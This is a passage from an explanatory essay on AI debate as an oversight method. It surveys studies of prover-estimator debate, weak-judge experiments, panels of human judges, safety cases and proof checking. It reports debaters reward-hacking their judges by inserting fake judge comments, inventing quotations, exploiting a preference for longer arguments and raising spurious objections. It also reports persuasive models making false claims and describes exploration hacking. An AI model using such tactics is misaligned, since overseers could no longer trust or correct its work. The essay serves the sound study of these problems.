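If the copy says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the opponent can attack the claim that the tub overflows. If it says the term includes the air, the opponent can attack the claim that the iceberg displaces more water. If copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge has to read only the exchanges that a debater quotes.

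Unlike a saved copy of a debater, a witness in court hears the earlier questions and can guess where the lawyer is heading. In theory, if debaters had unlimited computing power, cross-examination would extend debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. But real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can then trust essentially only what the debaters can verify with it.

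Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. The debater defending the drug doesn't know which of the hundred steps in its argument is wrong either, so its copies can answer every question consistently.

### Asking for estimates instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be right. With Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, the debate runs as follows:

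1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob states a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few smaller ones that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other.
4. If the new probabilities imply that Bob's earlier one was wrong in the direction Alice named, Alice gains points and Bob loses them. If they imply an error in the other direction, Bob gains points and Alice loses them.
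5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges a small claim directly, and the scoring uses this answer in place of new probabilities from Bob.

Suppose Alice presents the hundred-step argument for the drug in a single round. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is 99% likely to be right. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is correct, and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is flawed. On average she gains nothing, even though Bob has no idea where the flaw is.

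Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always make estimates good enough to keep Alice from gaining by lying, using only moderately more computation than she does. The computation their proof allows for grows about eightfold with each extra claim in a round, so Alice has to split her argument into a few claims at a time, over more rounds.

#### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob could use the same estimates dishonestly. Suppose all hundred of Alice's steps are right, but Bob says that exactly one is wrong. Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion, but the 99% estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point. Alice gains only 0.01 by challenging any one step.

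Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors about its parts cannot cause a large error about the whole. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. For the hundred-step argument, ρ is 100 because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

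One example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 200 out of 300 studies do. The majority disappears only if at least 50 of those 200, or a quarter, are wrong. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of this is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together, so ρ is only 4 for this argument.

The value of ρ also affects how many debates training needs. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for any earlier losses. With d levels of splitting, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power d. With three levels, raising ρ from 4 to 20 multiplies that number by 125.

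If the argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still defeat false claims, but true claims will lose as well. This makes the procedure safe but not very useful. Mathematical proofs are a clear example because one false step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest instead having a computer check the parts of an argument that are proofs.

The theorem has other limits. It assumes that Alice can answer all the smaller questions that an honest argument raises, and it guarantees good incentives on average, not the right answer to every question. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found an error in an earlier version of the paper and corrected the definition of stability in a version dated July 2026. The paper leaves to future experiments how well the method works with language models and how often real arguments are stable.

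### Training rewards whatever wins

Prover-estimator debate ends with a person judging a small claim, and the theorem assumes that judgement is correct. If people make predictable mistakes, training can teach a debater to win by exploiting them instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. Suppose a judge slightly favours longer arguments. A debater that varies the length of its arguments during training will win a little more often with the longer ones. Because training rewards a win regardless of the reason for it, each of those wins makes long arguments more likely next time.

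*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on whether more persuasive arguments are also more accurate. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. They also used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

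Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on share of claims that were accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicted would persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
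| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a Llama model to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The most effective instruction, to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. With this instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

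False claims seem to have been a side effect of this rather than the reason it worked. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. People apparently responded to the amount of information. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, more than almost anyone could check in a few minutes. Of these, 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

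These conversations had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. Khan and colleagues found that greater persuasiveness made AI judges less accurate with consultants but more accurate with debaters, and an opponent could have challenged some of the false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't measure whether participants ended up with more accurate beliefs, only whether the models' claims were accurate. Their study gives reason to worry about rewarding persuasion, but it doesn't show that debate fails.

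#### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Debate would be safer if AI systems were naturally less persuasive when lying. Most experiments can't test this, because a debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore first measured what models believed. They asked four models 300 questions about moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, repeating and rewording each one. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave consistent answers, and had the models debate both sides of each before an AI judge.

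All four models won more often when arguing for what they believed. This fits the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But when a different AI model compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it rated the ones that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions may explain the first result. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question in 84.5% of its decisions, even though the debaters and their positions changed. Models trained on similar data may share many opinions, so a debater arguing for its own view may often have been arguing for what the judge already believed. The questions also had no known right answers, and a model that believes something false would gain the same advantage.

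The experiment also let the debaters choose a side. When the researchers described a judge who would disagree with a model's view, the model often defended the judge's view instead, even without special training. Without such a description, models rarely changed sides.

### What changes as the gap widens

Researchers can't yet recruit debaters that are superhuman at everything, so they study the gap in ability by having weaker AI models judge stronger ones. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues did this with mathematics, coding, logic and images. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the experiments with hidden stories, where the judge needed a debater to reveal the evidence. The models from 2024 are now far out of date, but the result suggested that much of debate's earlier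 success had come from finding quotations.

Elasky and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They used four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a test involving code with a hidden backdoor, and a war game. They studied nested oversight, in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. For a given gap in ability, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but the success rate fell in every game as the final system became stronger.

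Elasky and colleagues' own experiment helps explain why results vary so much. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle from a test called ARC-AGI-2. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the solution was correct. The experiment compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

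The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and wrong ones. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Task | Proposer and judge | Solved alone by proposer / judge | Gain from debate, in points | Checked for itself, consultancy | Checked for itself, debate |
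|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

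Debate helped in the three of the five pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In those pairings, the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge did less checking once the critic had spoken, often just summarising what each side had said.

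The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it benefited about as much as a judge that could solve nearly two thirds of its problems. A judge that cannot find the rule behind a puzzle may still see that a proposed rule does not fit one of the examples. This is demonstrability again, and it suggests that debate can work across a wide gap in ability if the critic can point to something the judge can check.

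The explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent in each pairing, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

Even so, this is stronger evidence for debate than beating ordinary consultancy would be, because the proposer never had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with a critic. The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and later replies almost never changed the verdict. However, these critics were free to agree with the proposer and had not been trained with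 rewards for winning.

### Debate as a training method

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models do train to win. Reward hacking means earning high scores without doing the task well. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is training in which an AI judge provides the scores. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not learn during training. It could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, and the model in training soon overtook it.

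In the ordinary version, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in Alice's favour. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge voted and was rewarded with the share of votes against Alice. In both versions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure what the model had learned, not to train it.

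Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge. Its solutions began to include fake comments from the judge or Bob. About 90% of them did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, so anyone who saw only the rewards would have thought training was going well.

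Debate prevented most of this. The judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before for much longer, and Alice did not learn to impersonate anyone. At peak accuracy, Alice solved 74.7% of new problems with debate and 72.6% without it, while a model trained on the correct answers solved 77.3%. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is only two percentage points, but Alice's accuracy then held steady with debate, whereas it declined without a critic. That stability matters more in practice than the higher peak, because on tasks without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

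#### Why critics needed a word limit

In early trials without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by penalising criticisms over a word limit, and tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, but Alice's accuracy held up. They think debaters will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

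A 150-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake, and it removes only one way of exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a separate study from the same year, in which Wells and colleagues found that debate training made solutions more accurate but that the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

The researchers told some versions of Bob, the critic, to be honest, confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws, but the reward for winning taught them to quibble anyway. During training, the same pressure also overrode an instruction for Alice to give wrong answers, and Alice still reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during training might be harder to correct.

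They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question, and the judge often believed Bob. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and Alice's solutions more accurate, although the replies also came to rely on capital letters and accusations. Elasky and colleagues had found that replies made no difference, perhaps because their critics had never learned to mislead. A reply seems most useful when the critic has learned to mislead and the judge is too weak to notice.

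One result is less encouraging for the idea that truth has a natural advantage. Kenton and colleagues also used the correct answers to train Bob in two other ways. Bob quickly learned to recognise whether a solution was right, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's verdicts changed too little or too inconsistently for Bob to learn what would persuade it.

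### How far can AI judges stand in for people?

Researchers use AI judges largely because training needs far more decisions than people could make. In their 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by humans and more than 75,000 by AI models. Debate helped single human judges but did not reliably help AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The commercial models were already right so often that there may have been more room for misleading arguments to lower their accuracy than for good ones to raise it.

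AI judges also have weaknesses that people may not share to the same degree. When debaters took turns in the 2025 experiment on models' beliefs, the AI judge favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing. Few people would be likely to accept a comment inserted into a solution as if it were their own. Other weaknesses look more similar in AI judges and people. Long criticisms swayed the AI judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, and the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' study changed their minds most when a model gave them a large number of facts. An experiment with AI judges can therefore suggest which tricks to test on people, but the size of an effect, and sometimes its direction, may not be the same in people.

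Kenton and colleagues point out that an AI judge need not stand in for a person. Companies could use each generation of models to judge the training of the next, and a slightly weaker AI judge would then be the realistic test. Their results apply more directly to that arrangement than to a person supervising a superhuman system. But their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, and the problems had answers that a computer could check. A larger gap between the models, or a question without a clear answer, might cause mistakes that did not appear in this experiment.

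## How should people who judge AI arguments be organised?

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for judging AI debates, with a panel, checks and voting rules. Anyone designing one has to combine results from courts, laboratories and AI experiments. Most safeguards also take some of the judges' time.

### Choosing the judges

Before the debate, judges should write down which answer they think is right and how sure they are. This takes a minute or two and doesn't make anyone more accurate, but it shows whether the debate helped. The answers should stay private because people who have voted in public tend to defend their vote. The debaters should not see them either, since AI models often argue for whatever they expect the judge to believe.

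An organisation can use these first answers to put judges with different prior beliefs on the same panel. Suppose that after a debate, judges who began with a true general belief are right 80% of the time, and those who began with a false one are right 40% of the time. If their errors are otherwise independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time when all three began with the true belief and 35% when all three began with the false one, an average of 62%. Mixed panels, with two judges of one kind and one of the other, average 66%. That is a small gain, but the worst panel is right 54% of the time instead of 35%. To mix panels this way, someone has to know which beliefs matter, and on a new question perhaps nobody does.

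People also differ in how well they judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell compare judges to "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. They hope researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' study judged 36 human debates between them and were right every time, which suggests that such people may exist. Some of this could be luck, because a judge who is right 84% of the time has a 4% chance of a perfect score over 18 debates.

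An organisation could also give less weight to judges whose confidence poorly predicts whether they are right, an option UK AISI raises. Identifying them requires test questions with known answers, which take time to write and judge. Irving and Askell leave open whether someone who judges well in one subject will do so in another, so the test questions should resemble the real ones.

### Checks and penalties

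Judges need something they can check. In Irving and Askell's example, debate could not settle the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey after Khan and colleagues' experiment, 81% said they had relied mostly on the verified quotations.

Checking is slow, and Recchia and colleagues found that people often do it badly on their own. Judges should probably check only the passages that the debaters dispute.

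Debaters should lose points for any statement that a check shows to be false, even if they win the debate. Small fines worked well in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, where the experimenters knew every answer. In practice, penalties would apply only to the statements somebody checks. Debaters could also learn to avoid penalties by being vague, so the rules should let an opponent demand that they say exactly what a statement means.

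### Voting, discussing and leaving a question open

Judges should vote before they talk, then discuss the case and vote again in private. The first vote preserves whatever independence they have, and the discussion lets someone who has noticed a mistake explain it. The extra vote adds little work, but deciding which vote should count is harder, since discussion seems to help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. One reasonable rule would be to let the second vote overturn the first only if someone has pointed to a fact or a step in the argument that the others can check.

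Judges should also be able to answer "undecided", since their confident answers tend to be more accurate. But the confidence required for a verdict should not be too high. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers given with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, 28% were left, and these were barely more accurate than the answers kept at a threshold of 75. Elasky and colleagues used a form on which the judge marked each debater correct or incorrect separately, so the judge could reject both.

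An undecided panel needs a default. Irving and Askell think doing nothing is usually safe, since an organisation can delay a decision and gather more evidence. However, this default favours a debater who wants nothing to change, because that debater only has to confuse the judges.

### A disputed software change

Suppose an AI system changes an online shop's software to keep copies of recently viewed pages, which makes the site faster. A second system objects that a customer might occasionally see someone else's order. The company asks five reviewers to decide whether the change is safe.

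The reviewers read a short description and record their first opinions. Three think the change is safe and two do not. The company chose them partly because they had disagreed about similar changes before.

In the debate, the first system states that every request goes through an account check. The second quotes the code that handles requests from the mobile app, which skips the check. The reviewers read the code and agree with the second system, so the first loses points. The first system replies that the fault could occur only if two requests arrived at almost the same time, and that 1,000 test requests produced no errors.

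The reviewers then vote without talking to each other:

| Reviewer | Right on past test cases | Weight | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2.20 | Unsafe |
| B | 80% | 1.39 | Undecided |
| C | 70% | 0.85 | Safe |
| D | 60% | 0.41 | Safe |
| E | 60% | 0.41 | Safe |

A simple majority would release the change by three votes to one. If each vote is instead weighted by the natural logarithm of the reviewer's odds of being right, "unsafe" leads by 2.2 to about 1.7. Reviewer A's odds, for example, are 9 to 1, which gives a weight of 2.2. These weights are the best ones if the reviewers make their mistakes independently.

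The lead depends on an uncertain estimate of reviewer A's accuracy. If the 90% came from only 20 test cases, A's true accuracy could easily be 75%. A's weight would then be 1.1, and "safe" would win. The company therefore releases a change only if "safe" leads by a wide margin, so it does not release this one.

The reviewers now discuss the case. Reviewer A points out that if the fault affects one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests would miss it 90% of the time. The shop handles a million requests a day, so such a fault would bring up the wrong page about 100 times a day. The others can check this arithmetic, and in the second vote three of them switch to "undecided". The company keeps the old code and runs 50,000 more test requests, which would miss such a fault less than 1% of the time.

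If each reviewer takes 40 minutes, the panel spends more than three hours in total on this change. At 200 changes a day, the company would need about 83 full-time reviewers. It could use panels only for the few changes that automatic tests and AI critics had not settled.

### How much judging a debate needs

In theory, a debate can leave a person with very little to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how many bits, or single yes-or-no facts, a judge has to inspect to decide a debate correctly. For a problem with a million bits of input, the judge has to inspect only about 20.

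The judge can read so few bits because one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation, and the other, Bob, points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob means and checks its result against the two values that went into it. If the computation has a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to identify the step, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and three more to check it.

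This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the bad step. The steps are also simple logical operations, whereas a person might need several minutes to follow one step in an argument about software. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list it as an open question whether debates between actual language models would need so little judging.

When debaters have limited computing power, the work a debate takes depends on how fragile the argument is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule under which Bob wins if he shows that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on a few of her smaller claims. Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because 50 out of 99 published papers support it. She loses because a mistake about a single paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all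 50 to find it.

If Alice instead says that two thirds of the papers support the assumption, Bob can pick one of those at random. If most papers do not support it, Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one that doesn't. When each paper's claim rests on two further layers of evidence that are equally robust, the chance that a single debate reaches a false claim falls to one in 64. A 95% chance of exposing the error would then require about 190 debates.

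Under this rule, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees good incentives only on average. But Li and colleagues also prove that, for arguments this fragile, no procedure that relies only on people's verdicts can work with substantially fewer judgements. A procedure that needed substantially fewer would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their verdicts.

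### Where the comparison with courts fails

Advice about juries is of little use against judge hacking, in which AI debaters learn to win by exploiting a judge's weaknesses. A lawyer usually faces a jury only once, and if a rhetorical trick raised the lawyer's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, it would take about 10,000 trials to tell this from luck. AI debaters can go through that many debates in training, often in front of the same AI model standing in for human judges, and training will reinforce the trick whether or not anyone notices it. An organisation should therefore keep testing its judges as the debaters improve.

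Lawyers and witnesses can also be punished for lying in court. A lawyer may be permanently barred from practising, and a witness may go to prison. An AI debater has no career, so its developer can only lower its reward or stop using it.

In a trial, the two sides normally hire different lawyers and experts, whereas AI debaters are often copies of one model. A copy can usually tell when the other is hiding something, but it can't point out a mistake that both would make. If a model overlooks 10% of software faults, a copy acting as the critic may overlook the same ones. A critic from a different developer might catch some of them, though the two sides might then be less evenly matched.

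Jurors also hear only one case, whereas people who check AI systems may review a long stream of work in which almost everything is fine. UK AISI warns that this makes it hard to stay attentive, and that reviewers may often be unfamiliar with the code they are checking.

AI debate also has advantages that no court has. A developer can give both sides equal skill, whereas in court one party may be able to afford a better lawyer. The developer can also rerun the same debate with the arguments in a different order to see whether the verdict changes.

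The greatest advantage is probably that organisations can include test cases with known answers. The shop could plant a fault in one in every 20 changes without telling the reviewers which. If the reviewers caught 80% of these faults, the shop could estimate how many real ones they miss. Courts have no comparable way to measure their juries' mistakes. Planted faults would also give bored reviewers something to find. But they take up time and are informative only if they are as hard to spot as real ones.

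### The safety case for debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what this argument would need if a developer had trained a system through debate. In its example, an AI system does research for the company that built it, working for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. The system then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre.

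The company would have to show four things:

- The system has learned to play the debate game about as well as possible.
- A system that plays the game well gives mostly correct answers.
- Its error rate stays low while it is in use, because the company keeps training it through debate.
- The errors that remain cannot add up to a disaster.

The quality of the judges matters most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to cancel out over many debates, but systematic errors would teach the system to give wrong answers. A panel vote helps with a single decision, such as whether to release a software change, because it reduces the effect of chance errors. In training, a developer may do better to give three judges a different debate each and use panels mainly to find mistakes that most people share.

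Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring judges' mistakes in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. But judges might make different mistakes on questions whose answers nobody can verify. The rules could also let debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong, but the developer would then have to stop debaters from blocking any question they expected to lose on.

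A major gap in the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a critic might never raise a good objection, to keep people from learning about it. The judges could do nothing about this, since they would never see the objection. Buhl and colleagues had several ideas for detecting exploration hacking but no reliable method.

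Another proposal is to hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate misses a serious error 20% of the time, independently, five debates would all miss it only 0.03% of the time. But debates between copies of the same model may all miss an error for the same reason. Requiring more debates also means rejecting more sound papers. If each debate wrongly rejects 10% of them, five independent debates would reject 41%.

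Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument was not strong given the techniques available in 2025. Even if researchers fill the gaps, it would apply only where a few mistakes cannot do great harm.

### When a computer can check the argument

In some fields, people can avoid judging the argument at all. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. About 45% came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on.

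One wrong step brought down three papers, and this kind of fragility makes obfuscated arguments hard to judge. None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a project for mathematicians who are learning the language. A proof checker such as Lean examines every step, and how persuasive the argument is doesn't affect the result.

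People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right statement. Xena gives an example in Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that if n is at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

About 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, came with code for one of its lesser results. An expert can usually spot such a mismatch quickly, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom recently produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

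Checkers can have bugs too, and AI systems have become good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that its checking method is consistent. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), by con-leche's creator, recounts how mathematicians used it in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

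Using several checkers follows the same reasoning as choosing a mixed panel, because a bug in one checker will probably not appear in the others. This may work better with checkers than with people, since programmers can deliberately build checkers in different ways. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

The online shop could settle part of its dispute by having an AI system write a proof that the new code never shows one customer's order to another, and having a computer check the proof. The reviewers would still have to decide whether the proven statement covers everything they mean by "safe", and an AI system could mislead them about that too.
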